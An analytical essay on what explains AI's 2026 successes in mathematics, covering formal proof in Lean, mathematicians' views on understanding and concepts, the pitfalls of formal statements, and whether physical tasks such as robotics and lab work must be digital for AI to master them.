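The last row is marked "plausible" because of the dates. Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November, according to an AP report carried by Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Claude began formalizing only then, it wrote about 3.4 million lines of Lean a day until the announcement, which many agents working in parallel might manage. But Claude could also have formalized parts of the proof earlier, and it would then have known which parts it could safely build on. Alpöge's timeline of the project begins on 6 October, so there was time for this.

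Formal proof came at the very end in this case and may not have produced the ideas, but it turned a claim that nobody could read into a theorem that experts accept. Alpöge admitted that he was announcing a complete argument before mastering all the mathematics around it. A few years ago, other mathematicians would have had little reason to believe him. Formalizing Hales's proof about stacking spheres took eleven years. Claude wrote the formal version of its own proof within weeks at most, and the community could check it in a day.

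### Why did the results come when they did?

If formal digitizability explained AI's success in mathematics, we would expect it to have come much earlier. Logicians had the necessary formal languages before anyone built an electronic computer. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that for some years only he and one colleague added code to it. By 2021, Lean was good enough to confirm a difficult new proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze. AI's results on famous open problems came five years later.

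Forecasters knew all this and still got the date badly wrong. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the projected date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, but he thinks the real expectation was still much later than 2026. The hypothesis had been stated in formal language in Mathlib the whole time, but that didn't help anyone predict when a proof would come.

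What did change was the cost of writing formal proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. He supposes that a page of a research paper would take 20 times as long. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, so by this reckoning people would have needed

166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours

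whereas GPT-6 Astra took 17. Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but this compares two different things. The first number is hours of human labour, and the second is time on the clock, during which OpenAI may have run many copies of the model. The factor of 20 is also a guess. Still, the drop is clearly enormous. Even in 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum, in *Beweisprüfer und KI*, that formalizing a one-page textbook proof took days or weeks, even when the computer already had all the necessary definitions.

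A defender of the formal explanation could therefore say that mathematics was formalizable only in theory until recently, when it became easy to formalize, which fits the dates better. But formalizing became easy largely because language models got good at writing Lean, so it is partly a result of the progress it is supposed to explain. It could still speed up later progress by giving models more formal proofs to learn from.

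Wei's verifier's law has a similar problem with dates, because Lean could check formal proofs quickly years before AI could find interesting ones. The law fits the dates better for proofs in prose, which became easier to check once models could translate them into formal proofs. But the 2025 Olympiad systems won gold without anyone translating their proofs.

### Can a property be required without setting the date?

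These dates are consistent with formal digitizability being necessary. Suppose an AI system can succeed at a task only if it has both a formal language for the task and enough ability to use it. The date of success then depends on whichever comes later. Mathematics had the formal language long before AI systems had the ability, so the date would depend on the models even though the language was also necessary.

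This defence is sound, but someone who uses it can no longer say that formal digitizability is sufficient for mastery, or use it to forecast a date for mastery without also forecasting the models' ability. They also need evidence that the formal language was necessary. Comparing mathematics before and after 2025 can't provide that evidence, because the language was available in both periods. A better test would compare the same model's performance, at the same time, in fields with formal checking and in otherwise similar fields without it.

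The results so far give no good evidence that models need formal checking to find proofs in general. Models solved Olympiad and First Proof problems in prose, and people could judge the answers. But the Riemann proof, at least in its original form, was too long for people to read, so formal checking seems to be needed to accept very long proofs quickly.

### Other explanations for the results

*Better general reasoning* fits the dates well. OpenAI said that its 2025 Olympiad result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing when answering, not from a method specific to mathematics. The later model that solved Navier–Stokes also showed what OpenAI calls unprecedented performance on its benchmarks, of which mathematics was only one. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games unrelated to theorems, jumped in the same months. But this ability may be less general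 than it looks. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Computing power was also important. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. They produced about 130 billion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model writes), an average of 13 million per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

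More computing doesn't guarantee a solution, though. OpenAI's agents used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems, but OpenAI reported no other Millennium solution. The comparison isn't completely fair, because the researchers moved agents away from those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. AlphaProof is better evidence, since vastly more computing only about doubled the number of problems it solved. Extra computing seems to help much more when the model is already good enough to come close.

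*The written record* helps explain which problems AI solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, because mathematicians were already getting close. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The Riemann proof derives from an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so one company's AI apparently used mathematics produced by another's within weeks. But most of the record is decades old, so it can't explain the timing on its own, and because most of it is in prose, it gives little support to the idea that formal language was the cause.

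*Expert labour* contributed to these results, though it is easy to overlook when headlines say that AI solved a problem. OpenAI's researchers mostly describe managing the agents, but Alpöge is a number theorist who chose the mathematical direction himself. Someone without his training might have got nowhere with the same model. The Riemann proof also depends directly on Mathlib, which volunteers spent years building and which now has more than a million lines. AlphaProof's translator also learned from experts' work. Outsiders don't know how many mathematicians the companies pay to write problems and solutions for training.

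*Prestige* explains why companies spend so much on mathematics, according to Harris, the mathematician who criticized the argument from Go. OpenAI began its Millennium effort after hearing that others had solved two of the problems. It spent more on one problem than the prize was worth, and didn't plan to claim the prize. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He admitted that the timing was bad but denied a commercial motive, according to 虎嗅网. Tao worries that companies use famous problems as demonstrations and seldom publish the failed approaches that could help mathematicians.

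Prestige also distorts comparisons between fields. If a company spends millions of dollars on a theorem and very little on translating Tlingit, the theorem may look easier for AI only because it got more attention. But fame alone doesn't produce a proof. The Riemann hypothesis was famous for well over a century, and many excellent mathematicians tried and failed to prove it.

Better models and more computing power fit the timing best of these explanations, because both changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026. The written record and human experts were also necessary, but they changed more slowly. Prestige affected which problems the companies tried.

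### What would settle the question?

The biggest gap in the evidence is how the companies trained their models. OpenAI says it began training the Navier–Stokes model on 28 August, but it doesn't say what it rewarded the model for. If it had the model write millions of Lean proofs and reinforced the ones that passed, formal proof would have helped produce the result, even if the agents never opened Lean while working on the problem. If OpenAI instead used answer keys and model graders, Lean might have contributed only during the final 17 hours. The same uncertainty applies to Claude and to the systems that won Olympiad gold with proofs written in prose.

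A log of when the agents first used Lean, and whether they changed their approach after it rejected a step, would also help show whether Lean guided the search or only checked the finished proof. The companies would also have to publish their failures. If models fail just as often with Lean as without it, formal checking probably isn't helping them find proofs, even if it is useful for checking them afterwards.

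The best evidence would come from training two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from answer keys and graders. Both copies would then write prose proofs for new problems, and referees would mark the proofs without knowing which copy wrote which. If the copy trained with Lean did better, formal proof would deserve some of the credit even for results that Lean never checked.

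## What in mathematics does a formal proof leave out?

A formal proof shows that a stated theorem follows from the axioms. Many mathematicians say that proving theorems is only part of their work. They also choose problems, find the right definitions, explain results and judge whether they matter. If these mathematicians are right, AI could surpass people at proving theorems without having mastered mathematics.

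### Understanding as the product

The best-known version of this view comes from Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In 2010 an undergraduate asked on the website MathOverflow what an ordinary person could add to a subject made by people like Gauss and Euler. Thurston replied that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He thought even Fermat's last theorem matters less for what it states than for the mathematics people had to develop and understand while trying to prove it.

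Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, starts from this reply in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argues that theorems have always been a stand-in for concepts. People could rarely prove a very hard theorem without inventing good concepts, so a proof was reliable evidence that its author had done so, and mathematicians gave out jobs and prizes for proofs. He thinks AI is breaking this link by finding proofs without inventing such concepts.

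He uses his own work as an example. The theorem he ranks second among his results took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture, the result that made his reputation.

Bessis also argues that a proof nobody understands adds little to mathematics, even if correct. Early in 2026 the company Math Inc produced a 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Many people in the Mathlib community were angry. They had been formalizing the same results in a form that others could reuse, which the number theorist Alex Kontorovich calls canonization, and would now get little credit for finishing. In the same essay Bessis imagined a company announcing a two-million-line Lean proof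 of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that. The proof that Alpöge announced seven months later was more than eight times as long.

### Concepts that fit human minds

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh asks what will happen to mathematical concepts. A concept condenses a long argument into something a person can hold in mind. Machines that do routine proofs also save mental effort, so people may stop needing some concepts. Venkatesh once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says he wouldn't have built it if a machine could have determined the sign.

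Venkatesh compares his solution to a problem from the 2024 Olympiad with AlphaProof's. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. This happens only when a = b = 1. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by one prime at a time, as number theorists habitually do, because arithmetic with such remainders works much like school algebra. AlphaProof immediately used remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not a prime.

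With a = 2 and b = 4, for example, ab + 1 is 9, which divides both 2ⁿ + 4 and 4ⁿ + 2 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but neither when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the two numbers therefore never becomes constant as n increases.

A trained number theorist can translate between the two solutions. But Venkatesh concludes that working prime by prime stands out partly because it suits human psychology, and there is no particular reason for a system with different limits to work that way. He thinks machines may change the language of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would be "almost mutually unintelligible".

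Mathematics could lose something even where a machine gives the right answer. Heinrich Weber, working by hand more than a century ago, favoured certain functions because they kept his calculations short. That advantage hardly matters with a modern computer. Yet in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, used the relations between those functions to solve a problem that Gauss had posed.

### Proofs that people can share

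De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that to count as a proof, an argument must be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can grasp its ideas and pass them on. They think proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone. They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, which is why many people treat formal proof as the ideal. But they think the large number of formal proofs coming from AI may lead mathematicians to want a different ideal.

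This standard seems to exclude work that mathematicians already accept. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, mention the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can survey. They also mention a computer search that showed a standard sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, and hardly anyone still looks for an error in that search.

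Tanswell and Berg argue that a language model's proof can never give properly mathematical justification, even if it is checked, because we can't be sure that the model uses the same concepts as we do. The argument is hard to apply to the steps of a Lean proof, since Lean's kernel accepts or rejects them regardless of which concepts the model uses. It is stronger when a model writes the formal statement of the theorem.

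### Tao's warning about speed

The Indian Express reports that Tao lectured at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. He said that continuing to pursue solved problems for their own sake now actively harms mathematics in the long run. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, so a tool that reaches the solution too quickly may stop people from exploring other approaches.

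These writers would probably react differently if an AI system published a short, clear proof of the Riemann hypothesis tomorrow. De Toffoli and Duede would have few objections left. Thurston's aim would be met once people had read and understood the proof. Bessis would want to know whether it contained a new concept. Tao would still worry that the answer had come before people had explored the mathematics around it. Venkatesh would expect a supply of such proofs, however clear, to change which concepts people bother to learn.

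### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true need more than a formal proof. Lean can catch errors like the wrong sign that made OpenAI withdraw three of its manuscripts the day after publishing them. The error was in one manuscript and invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement, and every definition it uses, matches what people meant.

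Suppose somebody wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. They write a definition and a theorem:

```
def TwinPair (p q : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2

theorem twins (n : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ, n < p ∧ TwinPair p q
```

Under the definition, p and q form a twin pair if both are prime and q is at least p and at most p + 2. The theorem is that there is a twin pair beyond every number n. But the definition also counts 11 and 11 as a twin pair, because equal numbers differ by 0. The author may have overlooked this case and thought "at most" was harmless because 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1.

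The condition `q ≤ p + 2` allows q to equal p, which makes the theorem trivial. There is always a prime p larger than n, as the argument with n! + 1 shows, and setting q equal to p completes the proof. Lean would accept this proof, which contains no mistake but has nothing to do with twin primes. Changing the condition to `q = p + 2` would repair the definition. The author could have found the fault by trying to prove that 11 and 11 are *not* a twin pair, but would have had to think of that case first.

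*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) gives a subtler example. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. This choice saves people from repeatedly proving that a denominator isn't zero. But it affects the statement that for every real number ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε, which is supposed to mean that 1/N becomes as small as anyone likes. In Mathlib, N = 0 satisfies the statement for every ε, so the theorem is trivial and doesn't help prove that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … approaches 0. The statement has to require that N be positive.

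The same convention could have affected the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib must give it one. If that value had been 0, the usual statement of the hypothesis would have been false merely because of this convention. Kontorovich imagined an AI system announcing an enormous, incomprehensible disproof that relied only on that value. Loeffler and Stoll worked out the value and found that it isn't 0.

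Programs can help find such errors. When Kontorovich tried AlphaProof on a project in number theory, it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the intermediate statements he had written, and he could usually see at once which assumption he had forgotten. This works only when the faulty statement is false. The faulty twin prime theorem is true, so a program could not disprove it, and the only warning would be a suspiciously easy proof.

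Christian Szegedy told Kontorovich that wrong definitions don't matter in the long run, because people will correct the useful ones as they use them and nobody will build on the useless ones. This is a good argument about a library that thousands of people use, but it is much less reassuring about a definition somebody wrote last week for one spectacular theorem. Kontorovich still holds himself responsible for every formal statement he relies on.

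A formal proof can also differ from the published argument. According to The Indian Express, a preprint claims that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in its paper. If so, the theorem may still be true and the Lean proof valid, because different arguments can establish the same statement. But people who study the paper would be reading a proof that Lean hasn't checked.

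### Four tasks besides proving

The four other tasks mentioned in the objection to formal proof are digitizable, because their results can be written down. But nobody has stated exactly what counts as success in any of them, so none is formally digitizable so far.

| Task | What a computer can record | What could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The problem | Whether work on it leads anywhere, which may take decades |
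| Forming a definition | The definition | Lean, for whether it makes formal sense; later proofs, for whether it is useful |
| Explaining a proof | The explanation | Tests of what readers can do afterwards |
| Judging importance | A verdict or ranking | Agreement with experts, who disagree with each other |

**Choosing problems.** Venkatesh quotes Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms and wrote in 1937 that the axioms of logic allow only one answer to what a(b ∨ c) equals, but "there is nothing in the postulates which requires us to ask the question". AI's best-known successes, from the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis, answered questions that people had asked, so they provide little evidence about AI's ability to choose problems.

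In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 panel discussion, *Live from ICM 2026*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said he thought it was obvious that AI would eventually ask questions people find interesting. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed that AI could already write interesting things, but said that it can improve at anything for which it has enough examples, whereas mathematicians train students to deal with situations unlike any they have seen.

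**Forming definitions** can be slower than proving. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who needed several months to find a name for the objects he calls diamonds, then two or three years to write the correct definition. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who examined AI solutions to the first batch of First Proof, noticed that the human authors often invented useful objects and terms as they worked, while the models usually "just plow ahead". Bessis rated the models' ability to canonize formal proofs at barely above zero. These two assessments of the models are experts' impressions from early 2026, not measurements, and developers have released much stronger models since.

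**Explaining.** Litt also found many of the correct AI solutions so badly written that their main ideas were hard to pick out. But people have learned from at least one AI proof. Kontorovich told the Quanta Magazine panel that a week after OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, human mathematicians used techniques from its solution to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. Explanation is probably the easiest of the four tasks to measure. Researchers could give some students an AI system's explanation and others a mathematician's, then see which group does better on new problems.

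**Judging importance.** John McKay remarked that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. Lean could check the sum instantly, but the check wouldn't show why it matters. 196,883 comes from the Monster, a gigantic object in the theory of symmetry, and 196,884 comes from modular forms, which seemed unrelated. People found the idea of a connection ludicrous, yet Richard Borcherds received a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that there was one. Vakil told the panel that this kind of taste can't be mechanized, and Kontorovich said he had dismissed results he later saw as breakthroughs. A model trained to predict experts' verdicts could therefore learn their mistakes as well as their taste.

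### Have mathematicians moved the goalposts?

Mathematicians who say that proofs aren't the point can look self-serving now that machines are becoming good at them. Bessis expects the public to see mathematicians as sore losers. Much writing about mathematics still treats proof as central, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls proving theorems "the most central activity" of the discipline. On the July panel, Venkatesh questioned that assumption and said that his own work felt more like storytelling.

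The dates support the mathematicians' case. Thurston wrote in 2010 and Huntington in 1937. Soon after David Hilbert published his axioms for geometry in 1899, Henri Poincaré complained that Hilbert showed no concern for the axioms' psychological origin.

Mathematicians have long said that their subject is more than its theorems, but they have rarely acted on that view. G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds", and Bessis says that the best jobs went to the people who proved the hardest theorems. Mathematicians can therefore hardly blame outsiders for judging the subject by its theorems.

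### Could AI learn to form concepts?

Models learned to write proofs largely from text, and definitions and explanations are text too. Bessis sees nothing magical about the human brain and thinks machines will probably surpass people at every part of mathematics eventually, though not just by continuing on their present course.

Training would be easier with a score. A program could, for example, measure how much a new definition shortens the proofs in a formal library. This might reward some of what mathematicians value, because good concepts do make arguments shorter. But brevity and usefulness can come apart, as Venkatesh shows with the definition of a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. Textbooks use several simple axioms. With the help of a program called OTTER, William McCune proved that this one is enough:

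x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The definition is correct, and no definition could have fewer axioms. Venkatesh says he could never use it in his course. A system rewarded for using few axioms would always choose it over the textbook version, so a useful score would also have to measure how well people can understand a definition.

### Avigad's wider view of AI

In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026), Avigad accepted that AI can prove research-level theorems and urged the profession to respond. In his August essay, he objects to responses suggesting that mathematicians should hand theorem proving over to AI and look for a "meaningful residue" of work that machines can't do.

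He wants them to use AI for more things. Neural networks can find patterns in mathematical data, search for interesting objects and solve differential equations, and older programs called solvers can work through huge sets of logical constraints. He concedes that none of these methods has come close to the success language models have had at proving theorems, but companies have spent orders of magnitude more on language models.

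Avigad disagrees with Venkatesh about how much machines will reduce the need for concepts. He argues that good concepts and notation make reasoning more efficient, for computers as well as people. A language model that multiplies large numbers by writing out every carried digit, for example, does work that a better method would avoid. He worries that scientists and businesses will take their problems to AI and stop consulting mathematicians. His optimism depends on mathematicians learning to build AI tools, but he thinks few can do more than prompt ChatGPT. Those who can, he says, have often had to leave the field because hiring committees ignore such work.

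### "AI can't do it" and "it wouldn't help if AI did"

People who make the objection often don't distinguish between two claims. The first is that AI can't choose good problems, form good concepts or explain proofs well, which is a prediction that better systems could refute. The second is that having AI do these things wouldn't serve the purpose of mathematics. No benchmark could refute the second claim, because it is about what people want, not what AI can do.

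To explain the difference, Kontorovich told the Quanta Magazine panel that driving a forklift into a gym to lift the weights is a misuse of the machine, even though it lifts them perfectly well. Janna Levin, a physicist and one of the hosts, said that students who let AI do their homework get full marks on it but then understand nothing in the exam.

If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston held, neither AI nor another mathematician can do the understanding for someone else. AI can still help people understand, so Thurston's view gives no reason to reject a good explanation just because a machine wrote it. It also doesn't imply that people will stop doing mathematics if AI becomes better at all of it. Venkatesh told the panel that when he arrived at graduate school, he found people much better at mathematics than he was, and he was happy to spend his life on it anyway.

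People also want different problems solved for different reasons. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for a century or two. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

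## Must a task be digital before AI can master it?

AI runs on computers, so it can only take in and put out numbers. But the result of its work doesn't have to be digital. A camera can turn a half-built wall into numbers, a program can work out where the next brick goes, and motors can put it there.

If AI had mastered even one physical task, that would show a task need not be digital. Drone racing comes close. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, an autonomous drone, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real course. But the races were all on that one course, and a human champion can race on others. Factory robots are weaker evidence. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites a count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow scripts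 or are controlled remotely.

A more plausible claim is that AI can master a physical task only if people can record or simulate enough of it for a system to learn from. It is hard to say how much is enough.

### How a physical task becomes partly digital

To fold a towel, a robot needs camera images of the towel and usually sensor readings of the angle of each joint. A learned program, which roboticists call a policy, turns these inputs into motor commands. The most direct way to train the policy is to have a person do the task through the robot. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, someone steers the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train a model on the recordings.

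Such recordings can leave out a surprising amount and still be enough to teach a task. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to insert a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, by adding more demonstrations. The designer of the test had assumed that the robot would need to sense force for both tasks.

The recordings don't always have to come from the same robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model folded laundry on a new robot without any laundry-folding data from that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the company built the model on an open language model from Google, so some of what the model learned came from text.

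Steering robots by hand is slow, and filming people is easier. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes how the robot maker Figure decided to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. A film shows what a person's hands did, but not the motor commands a robot would need to do the same.

A simulator avoids both problems, because a robot can practise in it day and night without breaking anything. But it has to resemble the world closely enough. Suppose a robot pushes a box along a shelf and lets go when the box is moving at speed v. The box slides a distance of

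d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², and μ measures the friction between box and shelf. At 1 metre per second, the box slides 17 cm if μ is 0.3 and about 26 cm if μ is 0.2. A robot that practised only with the higher friction could push a real box off the end of a slippery shelf.

Developers reduce this problem by varying the simulator at random. If the friction changes from one attempt to the next, no single push always works, and the policy has to learn to adjust to how the box moves. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a movement controller that trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomized environments at once, and then ran directly on real robots. Swift's developers also used measurements from real flights to correct their simulator.

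Random variation covers only what the simulator includes. If the simulator doesn't model sticky jam, varying the friction won't prepare a robot for a plate with jam on it.

### What robots could do in 2026

In September 2026, Figure reported a test of a newer system, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes near San Francisco that were not used in its training. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot's chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed. It had learned these chores elsewhere, and a trial counted as a success only if it finished the whole chore.

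The robot succeeded in 56 percent of trials. If each chore had that chance of success independently, it would finish all three in about 18 percent of homes. These are the company's own figures, and outside researchers haven't reviewed them.

The comparison with an otherwise similar model is more informative. That model received the same training on the chores but no pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. The amount of recorded housework is growing, whereas chess was no more digital when AI mastered it than it had been before. If Figure's numbers hold up, the supply of digital records may predict progress on physical tasks better than digital form predicts progress on tasks that were always digital.

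Language models without bodies can also steer robots, though their success varies widely by task. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in which nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put five dishes in the rack. The robot moved boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between its palms, which is roughly what Moravec's paradox would suggest.

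Some of the difficulty comes from how the model is connected to the robot. In a separate experiment, Astra used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright. Better control software, with no change to the model, raised its success from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Success rates also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. *X-World* (2026) reports 98 successes in 120 real trials of six jobs, such as moving a bowl into a drawer, against 54 for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. On the tasks in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which require common sense about objects, no policy tested, including π0.5, succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. The policies failed every task that involved one object being inside another and every test of remembering an object that had gone out of sight. They failed the memory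 tests because they couldn't use what they had seen earlier, a problem that better robot hands wouldn't fix.

### Hassabis's three marks of a suitable problem

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, looks for three things in a scientific problem before giving it to AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. His standard example is predicting the shape of a protein, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

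A protein is a chain of smaller units, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The *search space* for predicting that shape is enormous. If each unit in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. The *objective* is clear because researchers can measure how far each predicted atom lies from its position in the real protein. Since 1994 they have held a regular contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. A public archive supplied the *data*, roughly 170,000 known structures. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

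The objective and the data make learning possible, much as in the rules of Wei and Karpathy. The huge search space instead makes a problem worth giving to AI, since a computer could try every answer in a small search space.

AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence as a string of letters and outputs its structure as a list of coordinates. It could skip the physical work of determining structures because laboratories had spent half a century crystallizing proteins, firing X-rays at them and recording the results. Predicting whether a new drug will help patients has a search space and, arguably, an objective, but it lacks comparable records. Each clinical trial takes years, most possible drugs have never been tested in patients, and nobody has a simulator of the human body accurate enough to supply the missing data.

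### When the better theory predicts worse

Even excellent records don't guarantee quick feedback. In *Terence Tao*, Patel asks the mathematician what the history of astronomy implies for AI. Johannes Kepler believed that the spacing of the six known planets matched the five regular solids, such as the cube. Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times as precise as any before them, showed that this theory was off by about 10 percent. Kepler worked on the same data for years before he found that the planets move in ellipses.

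Copernicus put the Sun at the centre decades before Kepler, but his theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. An AI system rewarded for accurate predictions would have rejected Copernicus's theory, even though putting the Sun at the centre was the better idea.

A false idea can also pass a check. Johann Bode fitted a formula to the distances of the six known planets from the Sun, and Uranus and Ceres were then found where it predicted. But when astronomers discovered Neptune, the formula was badly wrong about its distance. Kepler's third law, which links a planet's distance to the length of its year, was based on the same six planets. Tao thinks Kepler was rather lucky that it turned out to be right.

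A score that rewarded simplicity as well as accuracy might have favoured Copernicus's theory, which Tao calls a lot simpler than Ptolemy's. But somebody would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Copernicus still needed some extra circles of his own. Tao thinks the worth of an idea depends partly on what later scientists make of it, so it may never be possible to train a system to judge ideas the way one can train it on narrower problems.

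Astronomy was slow to settle the question even though its data was easy to digitize, since planetary positions had been recorded as numbers in tables the whole time.

### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

In his April 2025 exchange with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan argues that if AI has to learn a job by doing it, it can improve only as fast as the job proceeds. Developers have to wait for real cases to come in, and people may not want a system to learn from mistakes it makes on them. He adds that the harm an error does matters separately from the supply of data. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing spends the user's money.

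Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs elsewhere. After ten million attempts at various video games, a system might need only ten thousand examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan accepted that this would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

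They disagreed about how far skills transfer, and the evidence since then is mixed. Figure's robot worked in homes it had never seen, without having to learn each one separately, which supports Cotra's view. But it relied partly on a large collection of recordings of people, and collecting those is itself slow, expensive work in the real world. Swift learned to race mostly in a simulator, but a race course is far easier to simulate than a wedding, where people may change their minds.

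Narayanan also doubted that some skills can exist in a fixed form. Running a successful company means doing better than rivals, and an AI system that every rival can use gives none of them an advantage.

### From digital advice to laboratory work

AI can also affect the physical world by telling people what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

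Four people in the language model group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The other measurements lean slightly towards the models:

- 68.8 percent of the language model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.
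- The language model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.
- An analysis that Hong and colleagues designed after seeing the results put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

At the time, the same kind of model was beating experts on written biology tests. Even so, part of the failure was digital. In the task that involved copying and joining DNA, the models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that manual skill could not have fixed. Both groups named YouTube, where one can watch somebody's hands, as the most helpful resource, which suggests that a lack of manual skill also played a part.

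The trial ran from June to August 2025. It is good evidence that high scores on written tests didn't carry over to laboratory work at that time, but models have improved a lot since, so we can't infer much from it about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

Developers can run a smaller-scale test of Cotra's idea of learning in one place and working in another by training a model on mathematics alone and seeing whether it gets better at anything else. If it does, a task might not need its own checker or much data of its own.

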